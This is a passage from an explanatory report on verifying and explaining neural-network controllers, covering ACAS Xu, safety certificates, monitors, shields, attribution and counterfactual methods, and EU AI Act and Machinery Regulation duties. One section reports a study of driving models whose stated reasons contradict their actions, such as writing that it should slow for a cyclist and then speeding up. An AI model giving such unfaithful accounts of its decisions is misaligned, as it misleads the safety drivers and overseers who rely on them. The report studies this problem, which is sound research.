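A network that satisfies all ten properties could still cause a collision, because each property concerns a single decision and a collision results from a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They found the system unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight ahead.

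One remedy is to keep the network and store its mistakes in a small table, which the system checks first. Christensen and colleagues call this a safety net. They tested it on simplified, open-source versions of the collision-avoidance logic, where the network was right for at least 97% of the entries and the table corrected the rest. The combination was almost a thousand times smaller than the original horizontal table and gave the same advisory at every grid point. This does not guarantee what the network does between grid points, so the system would have to round its measurements to the nearest grid point or need some other protection.

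### What verification tools can handle now

Most current tools calculate bounds instead of working through combinations of units. Suppose a network for the braking car computes

score(brake) − score(hold) = max(0, gap) − max(0, gap − 0.5),

and an engineer wants to prove that it brakes for every gap from 1 to 2. The difference is always 0.5, so the claim is true. But a program that bounds the two terms separately gets 1 to 2 for the first and 0.5 to 1.5 for the second, and concludes only that the difference lies between −0.5 and 1.5. If it divides the range into four equal parts, the lower bound in each part rises to 0.25, and the proof succeeds.

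Better tools keep track of how the terms depend on each other and need fewer parts. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the annual competition for neural-network verification every year from 2021 to 2025. Such tools can now answer most of the original ACAS Xu questions in seconds or minutes and handle image networks with millions of weights. For images, though, they usually check whether a tiny change to one picture can alter the result. This is much easier than proving something about every picture a car's camera might record, a set nobody knows how to specify.

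The range of inputs can therefore matter as much as the size of the network. Dividing each of five inputs into four parts gives 1,024 regions, and doing the same with ten inputs gives more than a million. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared a network with the ACAS Xu table region by region. The study needed 304,000 regions, even though it fixed both speeds and considered only one value of the time variable. Christensen and colleagues also cite a comparison of methods for collision avoidance, which concluded that no existing tool is both scalable and able to settle every question. In 2026, a certifier can reasonably expect proofs of specific properties for a small network with a few meaningful inputs, but there is no comparable proof of safe driving for a large network that drives from camera images.

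### Certificates that a program can check

Bak and Tran had to follow the aircraft through many steps. A certificate can make this unnecessary. It is a function that assigns a number to each state of the system, chosen so that a condition on single steps guarantees a property of all its future behavior.

A barrier certificate *B* proves safety. It is at most 0 in every starting state and greater than 0 in every unsafe state, and it satisfies

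if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0,

where *x′* is any state that can follow *x* under the controller. The system starts on the safe side and no step can take it across, so it stays there forever.

For the braking car, B = 1 − gap is enough. B is at most 0 for gaps 1 to 4 and equals 1 for gap 0. That leaves the eight rows of the table to check. At gap 1, and at gap 2 with high speed, the car brakes and the gap doesn't shrink. At gap 2 with low speed, the car holds its speed and the gap shrinks to 1 at worst. At gap 3 with high speed, the gap can also shrink to 1, and in the other rows it stays at least 1.

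A Lyapunov function *V* proves that the system approaches a target. It is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it satisfies

V(x′) < V(x) for every state x other than the target.

Suppose a neural network controls the heating in a room, and *e* is the difference between the actual and the desired temperature. If a program can prove that each step reduces the size of *e* by at least 20%, then V = e² falls by at least 36% per step. A ten-degree difference then shrinks to about one degree or less in ten steps, however the network computes its outputs.

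Computers can also learn certificates. In a method that Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao published in 2019, one program trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together while another searches for states that violate the conditions. These states go into the training data until the search proves that none remain. The final check is valid however the certificate was found. But the check must cover a whole region of states, so it becomes difficult as the number of variables grows. Most published examples are small systems such as pendulums and simplified drones.

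The certificate for the braking car would be valid for all 32 controllers that the permissive controller contains, including the one that always brakes. It proves that the gap never reaches 0 but doesn't show when the car brakes. This is convenient for a manufacturer, who can retrain the controller and check the same certificate again. But a certifier who sees only the certificate cannot tell a useful car from one that always brakes.

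### Wrong models and rare events

Any error in the model or the specification carries over into the proof, so engineers also need tests that do not depend on either. The ACAS X tests included encounters recorded from real aircraft, which could reveal errors in the model that encounters generated from it could not. A certifier should therefore ask where the test cases came from as well as how many there were.

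Testing alone cannot provide enough evidence about rare events. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10 million hours, engineers need about 30 million hours without a failure, which would take a single aircraft more than 3,400 years of nonstop flight. Strictly speaking, they would have to start again after any significant change to the controller.

Simulation is faster. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* mentions billions of virtual flight hours for this family of systems. But these hours are useful only to the extent that the simulation includes the situations that cause real accidents. If no simulated pilot ignores an advisory, more hours will not reveal what happens when a real one does. Engineers can also search deliberately for failures. In 2015, Ritchie Lee and colleagues used a learning algorithm to find likely sequences of events in which a prototype of ACAS X failed to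 prevent a near collision. A search like this finds faults efficiently, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that there are none.

### Monitors and independent backups

People who rely on proof and testing usually accept these limits and add protection during operation. A monitor watches the system and switches control to a simpler backup when something looks wrong. Lui Sha described this arrangement in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). The complex controller can be opaque if the monitor and the backup are dependable.

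For the braking car, the monitor could brake whenever gap − speed ≤ 1. This would prevent a collision in the model whatever the neural network chose. The monitor is itself a readable controller. Relying on proof and testing is therefore more compatible with readability than its proponents sometimes suggest, since it works best when the part that guarantees safety is small enough for people to check.

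A monitor can also detect signs that the system has left the conditions its evidence covers, such as a sensor reading outside the tested range. The system then needs a safe fallback. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. A monitor that is too sensitive will interrupt normal operation so often that people stop trusting it. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

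The benefit of a backup also depends on whether it fails independently of the controller. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the backup fails to correct one error in 1,000. If these failures are independent, an accident happens once in 10 million hours. If one error in ten comes from fog that blinds both systems, an accident happens about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Separate software does little to prevent this if both programs use the same camera.

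When the backup is a person, or relies on one to act, engineers also need evidence about how people respond, as the collision over Überlingen shows.

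## The case for explaining single decisions to the person who must act

A pilot who gets a sudden advisory to climb has a few seconds to follow it or ignore it. The 300 MB table behind the advisory is no use in that time, and neither is a proof about the table. But the pilot may badly want to know why the advisory is to climb when an air traffic controller has just said to descend. Some researchers therefore think of an explanation as something developers owe to a particular person for a particular purpose. That person needs only the reason for one decision. Some laws also grant a right to an explanation, but the practical argument is that people who must act on a decision, or answer for it, do this better if they know the reason.

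### Why this and not that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Its most important finding for controllers is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. "Why is the car braking?" usually means "why is it braking instead of holding its speed?" Miller calls the event that happened (braking) the "fact" and the event the person expected (holding speed) the "foil".

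The right answer depends on the foil. Suppose the braking car from the earlier examples brakes at gap 2 and high speed.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why is the car braking instead of holding its speed? | At this speed, holding could close the gap completely |
| Why is it braking now, when it held its speed at the same gap a minute ago? | Its speed was low then and is high now |
| Why is it braking when the car in the next lane is not? | The car in the next lane has a gap of 4 |

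All three answers are true, but the third is no help to a passenger who asked the second question.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule for such answers. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case without Q. This makes a contrastive question easier to answer than a general one, because the explainer can leave out whatever the two cases share. The second answer in the table leaves out the gap, though the car would not have braked at gap 4.

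A readable controller can supply these answers directly. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), a robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to reproduce from memory, and ends the exercise after a wrong answer. A caregiver asks why the robot did not show the sequence again. The answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have shown the sequence again if the level had been 0.7 or lower. This threshold is part of the controller, so the explanation does not rely on guesswork.

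Some philosophers doubt that every explanation is contrastive. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that some questions have no foil and require an unbroken chain of causes as an answer. Accident investigators often ask such questions, since they need the whole sequence of events and may not yet know which part was abnormal. Contrastive answers therefore seem better suited to operators than to investigators.

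People often ask just "why?", and a program then has to guess the foil, the alternative they have in mind. Miller also suggests that if the aim is to create trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better than the true one. This would be a terrible policy in a cockpit, where the pilot has to distrust the system when it is wrong. Miller separates explanations from justifications, which give reasons why a decision is good, whether or not those reasons played any part in it. An explanation of a neural network's decision can easily turn out to be only a justification.

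### Explaining a network from the outside

Post-hoc methods explain a controller's decisions without changing the controller. One family, feature attribution, scores each input by its influence on the decision. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) names SHAP as one such method for showing how an aircraft's speed, altitude or position affects the recommended action. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each changes the output.

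Let the braking car's output be 1 for "brake" and 0 for "hold". The car brakes in three of the eight states, so the average output is 3/8 before we know anything about the current state. Suppose the gap is 1 and the speed is high.

| Order | Output after each step | Credit to gap | Credit to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap first | 3/8, then 1, then 1 | 5/8 | 0 |
| Speed first | 3/8, then 1/2, then 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
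| Average | | 9/16 | 1/16 |

Speed gets a small positive score, although the car brakes at gap 1 whatever its speed. The calculation is correct, because it compares this state with the average over all states. But an operator could easily and wrongly conclude that a slower car might not have braked. For controllers that take images as input, a saliency map similarly highlights the regions that most affect the output.

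Counterfactual methods search for a similar state in which the controller would have acted differently. They fit Miller's finding better, and anyone can check a counterfactual by giving the changed state to the controller. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four of these methods on a simulated bike-sharing system, where a neural network decides how many bikes to move between five stations. All four methods found a counterfactual for 99 of the 100 states tested.

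One of them, GANterfactual-RL, trains a second network to turn a state into a similar one that leads to another action. After about 16 hours of training, it produces each explanation in less than a millisecond, but only 82% of its counterfactuals were plausible. The rest broke basic rules, for example by putting more bikes in a station than it can hold. The other three methods search only states that the system could actually reach. All of their counterfactuals were plausible, but each took between 35 and 191 seconds on average, which is far too slow for a driver but fast enough for an investigator. One of these three methods looks for earlier actions that would have led to a different decision now.

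A single counterfactual also covers only one case. If a passenger knows that the car would have held its speed at gap 3, they still don't know what it would have done at gap 4. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose whether to estimate house prices themselves or leave the estimates to an AI. Single counterfactuals had no confirmed benefit over no explanation, but counterfactuals that gave a whole interval improved both understanding and trust. For a controller, an interval explanation could be "the car holds its speed at any gap of 3 or more". This is harder to check than a single counterfactual, because the network has to behave the same way throughout the interval.

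Summaries of behaviour show people what the controller does in a selection of situations. A common method is to select states where the best action is much better than the worst, as Gajcin and colleagues did for their 100 states. A summary can give operators a sense of the system's strengths before they use it, but it does not explain the decision they are looking at. A selection based on the network's own estimates will also leave out dangerous states that the network wrongly rates as harmless.

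### Testing whether the explanations are true

All these methods face the objection that the explanation may misstate how the controller decides. It is hard to find out how often this happens. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that nobody knows the true inner workings of a deep network, so a plausible explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 game console so that researchers can apply attribution methods to it. Every step of the console is known, so researchers can compare an explanation with the real mechanism. Maier and colleagues have shown that such tests are feasible but have not yet ranked any methods.

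Other researchers change the input and check whether the explanation still holds. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this for a network that plays Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The saliency map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which seemed to support the popular idea that such networks learn to aim for tunnels. If this were right, the highlighted area should have moved with the gap when the researchers mirrored the wall, but it did not. They also collected 46 claims about network behaviour that other papers had drawn from saliency maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, which then need testing.

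*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The scores correlated modestly, between 0.26 and 0.28, with how much a feature mattered, but their correlation with the direction of its effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An operator needs to know the direction, such as whether high speed counted for braking or against it. SHAP may do better on a controller with a few meaningful inputs than it did on features inside a language model.

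Language models can also write explanations in plain words, which makes their mistakes harder to spot. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) grades such explanations against exact answers. For seven small decision problems, Gross and Spieker used the program Storm to calculate the true answers to questions such as which action is best, which of two states is safer, and whether the goal is still reachable. They then put the same questions to three language models.

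| Model | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Random guessing | 51% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% |

Scores varied widely between problems. Qwen3.5 got 99% on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but only 59% on a scheduling problem where random guessing got 53%. The model may have memorized the puzzle's widely published solution. Larger models may do better on the scheduling problem, but even a perfect score would show only that a model understands the situation. Gross and Spieker treat this understanding as necessary for a faithful explanation. It is not sufficient, because a model can correctly identify braking as the best action and still be wrong about why the network braked.

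Some driving systems write down their reasons before they choose a path. The stated reasons often do not match the driving, although they should be more faithful than an explanation added afterwards. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, made five checks, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the stated reason. They used Google's Gemini to run the checks, after finding that it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases. In about 20,000 German driving scenes, the model version trained to follow human drivers' paths as closely as possible passed all five checks only 43% of the time. Training that also rewarded consistency raised this to 61% but increased the path error by about 4%.

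Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards into 66 scenes. In one, with a cyclist in the road, a model wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. The best model gave a suitable reason and a matching response in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a leading open model. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so the low scores may partly reflect the unfamiliar pictures. Still, a false explanation like this is worse than none, because a safety driver who reads that the car is about to slow down may wait too long to brake. Even passing all five checks doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, as the researchers acknowledge, because the model may have chosen the path in some other way and written a reason that happens to fit.

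### Explaining the shield instead of the network

Rieder and colleagues avoid the problem of faithfulness by explaining the shield that blocks risky actions rather than the network, which stays opaque. The shield is derived from a model and a safety specification, so a program can calculate exactly why it blocks an action.

The calculation starts with the risk of a state *s*, which is the lowest probability of violating the safety specification within the next *h* steps that any controller could achieve:

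risk(s, h) = min_π P_π(violation within h steps from s).

The risk of an action *a* averages this over the possible next states:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s,a) · risk(s′, h − 1).

In the braking car's probabilistic model, braking is always safe, so the risk is 0 in every state before a collision. Holding at gap 2 and high speed keeps the same gap with probability 0.6, leads to a smaller gap with probability 0.3, and causes a collision with probability 0.1, so its risk is 0.6 · 0 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.1. The engineers set a risk limit, and the shield uses it to sort the states.

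| Category | Risk of the available actions | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All within the limit | Every action |
| Critical | Some within the limit, some above it | Only the actions within the limit |
| Dangerous | All above the limit, but no violation yet | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | A violation has already happened | Nothing |

With a limit of 0.075, gap 2 at high speed is a critical state and the shield blocks "hold". With a limit of 0.15, the shield allows both actions. People could misunderstand this limit, because the formula assumes that the system behaves as safely as possible after the action. If the network keeps choosing "hold" in this state, the car has a 25% chance of a collision, as with the ε-optimal tree, even though every decision is within the limit.

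The explanation has three levels. The first two are the decision trees from the earlier highway example, one for the four categories and one for the allowed actions. The third is an execution tree, which the program builds if someone asks why the shield blocks a particular action. It shows what the action could lead to.

In the paper's introductory example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle and the shield blocks it from keeping its speed. The first tree shows that the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that only braking is allowed below 5 metres, and that the vehicle could also keep its speed at a greater distance. The execution tree shows that keeping its speed would bring the vehicle 2 metres closer, after which it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked. This is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, with the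 blocked action as the foil.

To build an execution tree, the program assumes that the system takes the blocked action once and the safest action from then on. It collects the most probable sequences of events that end in a violation until their combined probability exceeds the limit, then merges those with the same beginning. On a frozen lake where the agent sometimes slips, the sequences that justify blocking one move north have a combined probability of 0.08, just above the limit of 0.075. The true risk may be higher, because the program stops collecting sequences once their total passes the limit.

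Rieder and colleagues tested the method on several highway settings and on an aircraft that must stay near the centre line while taxiing. They measured explainability by the number of nodes.

| Setting | Shield entries | Single tree | First level | Second level, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
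| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing aircraft, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Layering saves the most in the earlier highway example, with three lanes and variable speed. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for this setting, just under 70 nodes for the first level and an average of 36 for the second.) Layering helps much less in the other settings. In three of the six, the first tree and an average second tree together have more nodes than the single tree, so most of the saving over the table comes from using a decision tree at all. A second-level tree can also be much larger than the average. With two lanes and variable speed, one has 81 nodes and the others are small, so the explanation is longest in one kind of situation.

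The trees also depend on tests that experts supply, such as whether the car can still brake in time. Many nodes in the largest first-level tree deal with special cases in which the car can escape by changing lanes. A suitable test would shrink the tree drastically, but someone would have to devise it.

Each second-level tree for this setting took up to 3.6 seconds to compute on average, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels 90 metres. Engineers could avoid this delay by computing all the trees in advance, since the first tree has a limited number of leaves.

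A more serious problem is that the car in this setting crashed a few times during training, although the shield was supposed to allow no risk. Rieder and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in their model of the highway. Because the trees reproduce the shield exactly, they also reproduce its errors about the road, and they must have shown at least one action as allowed that then led to a crash.

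Nobody has yet tested whether people understand these explanations. The researchers leave a user study to future work, along with using generative AI to put the trees into words for non-specialists. However, a language model may describe a correct tree incorrectly, which could bring back the problem that the shield's trees avoid.

### Is it enough to explain the safety limits?

If the shield allows only one action, its trees fully explain the decision, whatever the network calculated. A driver who wonders why the car is suddenly braking learns that every other action was too risky. But if the car brakes in a safe state, the trees show only that the shield allowed every action. The driver can tell that, according to the model, there is no emergency, which may be enough to decide not to intervene. The trees don't show whether the network reacted to something real or misclassified a shadow as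 a pedestrian.

Operators also care about decisions that are safe but poor. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers watched computer agents direct simulated traffic, while a display showed which aircraft each agent had treated as relevant. They noticed that one agent gave too much weight to the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, when the difference in speed was only 12 knots. An explanation of a shield would have exposed this fault only if the shield itself had been too cautious. Operators who supervise a system for hours therefore need some information about the network's own choices, even if it comes from less reliable methods. They should treat it as a hint and not as a reason to trust the system.

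The shield is the right thing to explain to a certifier. If the model is accurate, the safety guarantee holds whatever the network does, so the certifier can concentrate on the shield and accept new versions of the network more easily. But explanations of single decisions are not enough. The certifier has to know that the shield is right in every state, which requires a proof or reading all the trees, and that the model matches the real road, which requires testing. The first-level tree is probably the most useful part, because an expert can check whether it classifies familiar situations correctly.

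An investigator has more time and asks more questions. If the system recorded its inputs, the investigator can rebuild the shield's trees for the moments before a crash and see which actions the shield allowed. If it blocked every action but one and the car still crashed, the investigator should look for a fault in the model, the sensors or the brakes, or check whether the state was already dangerous. If the shield allowed several actions and the network picked the one that led to the crash, the trees do not explain that choice, but the investigator can rerun the recorded network with changed inputs to see whether it would have braked at a lower speed or a smaller gap.

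This works only if somebody planned for it before the accident. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent that records each conflict between aircraft, the strategy it chose and the resulting changes to its plan, so controllers can replay its decisions step by step. A car with a shield would need a similar record of what its sensors measured, which actions the shield allowed and which one the network chose.

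## What legislation requires

Engineers can choose to keep such records or install a readable controller. The EU has adopted binding rules on the transparency of AI, but none of them requires a controller that people can read, and many barely apply to robots, vehicles and aircraft. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless write of "legally binding explainability" for learned controllers, which suggests that a law does require such measures.

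### The documents behind the claim

The first of the three documents that Chakraborty and colleagues cite is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of experts wrote for the European Commission in 2019. Companies can choose whether to follow them. The experts want people to be able to demand an explanation when an AI system significantly affects their lives. They accept that it isn't always possible to explain why a black box produced a particular output, and suggest other measures for such cases, including traceability and audits.

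The second document is a 2020 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does not regulate AI. The final version, which NIST published in 2021, lists four principles for explainable AI.

| Principle | Meaning | Invented example for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | A display gives a reason whenever the car brakes |
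| Meaningful | The intended audience can understand the explanation | The driver gets one sentence, the engineer a decision tree |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system works | The car really did brake for the reason on the display |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | The car hands over to the driver in thick fog |

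This checklist is useful, though voluntary. A decision tree that controls the car satisfies the third principle automatically. An explanation added to a neural network may satisfy the first two principles but fail the third. The tree does not satisfy the fourth by itself, because it returns an action even for states its designers never considered.

The third document is the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that the proposal gave no rights to people affected by AI systems; the right to an explanation came later. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators had produced. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so Chakraborty and colleagues could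 have cited a binding law in 2025. The remaining question is whether the Act supports their claim.

### Which controllers the AI Act covers

The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A controller trained by reinforcement learning easily fits this definition, but a synthesised lookup table is a less obvious case. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, includes a list of AI technologies for the bodies that assess AI systems, with one code for systems based on search and optimisation and another for systems that learn from their environment. The list does not change the definition, but it suggests that the Act can cover synthesised controllers as well as learned ones.

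The definition does not depend on whether people can read the result. A company that distils a network into a decision tree with seven tests therefore probably has the same duties as one that installs the network itself.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a controller can be classified as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, if the product requires third-party assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

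The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI systems that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or optimisation no longer count as safety components. A system still counts, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of lane assistance, which a manufacturer may sell as a convenience but could steer the car into a collision. The change will therefore help few makers of controllers, since most systems that steer, lift or brake can injure someone when they fail.

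### Transparency and human oversight

According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk. Such a system is a good test of the Act's transparency rules because it acts on the physical world. Suppose a city buys one in which a neural network decides how long each light stays green.

Article 13 sets out the manufacturer's obligations to the city. In the Act's terms, the manufacturer is the provider and the city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce its accuracy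 or create risks.

The manufacturer can do most of this without examining the network's internal workings. The output is a command such as "keep this light green for another 20 seconds", which the city's engineers can understand without knowing why the network produced it. The manufacturer's instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". If the system provides no such information, the manufacturer can argue that there is nothing to describe.

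The city could argue for a stricter reading. Article 13 requires transparent operation, which seems to go beyond an understandable output, and recital 72 of the Act states that deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works". If the network keeps an ambulance waiting at a red light, the city may need to know why before it can decide whether to trust the network again. But recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot create duties, and Article 13 does not specify the "appropriate type and degree of transparency".

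The weaker reading seems more plausible, though the courts have yet to settle it. Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre also favoured it in 2023, concluding from the proposal that the Act relies on documentation and human oversight rather than requiring explainable AI or banning black boxes. The adopted text of Article 13 gives little reason to think otherwise.

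The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". When interpreting the output, the overseers should take into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", which suggests that the legislators expected some systems to need such tools.

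Providers can also build oversight measures into the system. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* mentions operational constraints that the system cannot override. A shield fits this description well. For the traffic lights, it could prevent two crossing directions from being green together, whatever the network outputs.

Authorities get more information than deployers do. Providers must give authorities technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it optimises. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, this would presumably include the rewards. Authorities can also demand the source code under certain conditions. These rules help a certifier examine how engineers built the controller, but a provider can comply with them and still deliver a network that nobody can interpret.

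### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* comes closest to the popular idea of a right to an explanation. It lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that has made a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

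The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, excluding point 2. The Austrian regulator RTR confirms that point 2 is critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A driver held at a red light by the city's network therefore has no right to an explanation under the article. A worker injured by a factory robot has no such right either, because Annex III does not list robots as such.

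Even where the right applies, the deployer has to explain only the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could do this without describing its whole model. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. Its examples are credit, insurance, jobs and housing, rather than control tasks such as braking and steering.

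It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026 as the date it applies, and the amendment did not postpone this. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council postponed these rules because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready. The main dates for controllers are now as follows.

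| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I, and new AI requirements for machinery |

A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Retraining a controller might count as a significant change, but the amendment does not settle this. Systems intended for public authorities, including the city's traffic lights, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

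The amendment also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk systems in Section A products, such as lifts and medical devices. For Section B products, Article 2(2) excludes nearly all of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14. It leaves mainly the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and a set of amendments to other laws.

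Section B also contains the main transport laws. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* begins with civil aviation security and two- and three-wheeled vehicles. *EU AI Act regulatory intersections* (Pliauskaite) lists seven transport laws that overlap with the Act, covering aviation, road and farm vehicles, and rail. When the Commission writes new rules under these laws, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, but it has considerable freedom to adapt them to each sector.

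### Robots and other machinery

Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces a 2006 directive and sets rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Engineers could meet the first requirement with a simple monitor that stops a robot arm at the edge of its area, even if a neural network controls every movement inside it.

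The regulation also requires machines to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep these data for one year. A system that makes ten decisions per second would produce about 315 million records in that time, or roughly 32 GB at 100 bytes each, so storage should not be a serious obstacle.

The regulation is less clear about what such a record must contain. A list of sensor readings and actions would let an investigator reconstruct what the robot did, but the phrase "decision-making process" could mean more. A manufacturer could record which tests in a decision tree led to each action, or the internal calculations of a neural network, though few people would learn much from those calculations. The record exists only so that national authorities can check compliance, and the regulation gives an injured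 worker no right to see it.

The section on ergonomics contains the most direct requirement for an explanation. Where relevant, designers should adapt self-evolving machines to communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what they are going to do and why. For example, a robot could display "waiting because someone is in the cell". This is close to the explanations of single decisions that Miller's research supports.

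It is unclear whether all these rules cover a network that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it. "Self-evolving" suggests a machine that changes during use, but the regulation also uses the term for safety systems based on machine learning, many of which never change after training. A manufacturer would be safer assuming that all the rules apply to such networks. Machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions also need a third-party assessment.

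Although machinery has moved to Section B of the AI Act, the Commission must add rules to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 that reflect the Act's requirements, including those on transparency, human oversight, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. Robot makers will therefore probably face versions of Articles 13 and 14. The Commission does not have to carry over the right to an explanation in Article 86.

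### Data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people in the EU a right to information about automated decisions since 2018. If a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means, and it has legal or similarly significant effects, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". (The GDPR calls the company the "controller", which has nothing to do with controllers that brake cars.)

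In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

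This last option is a counterfactual explanation, such as "the car would have held its speed at gap 3". The ruling suggests that a readable model is neither necessary nor always sufficient. A tree with 3,000 tests would hardly be intelligible to a bank's customer, but a bank with an opaque model might satisfy the Court with a few well-chosen comparisons. These comparisons would have to be true, since the Court requires an account of what the company actually did. A surrogate tree with imperfect fidelity would be a risky basis for that account.

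A company cannot withhold information simply by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

This right seldom applies to physical controllers. A robot arm that sorts metal parts processes no personal data, and neither does a controller that keeps two aircraft apart using their positions. A car's camera may record identifiable pedestrians, and a decision not to brake can affect them. But the GDPR's examples are refused credit applications and automated recruitment, and it is hard to treat each movement of the brake as a decision of this kind.

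The right to an explanation is more likely to matter when a controller singles out a person or household. Suppose an electricity company uses a household's consumption data to decide automatically when to switch off the household's heating. The household could not rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, but it might still have this right under the GDPR, because the Act leaves data-protection law intact.

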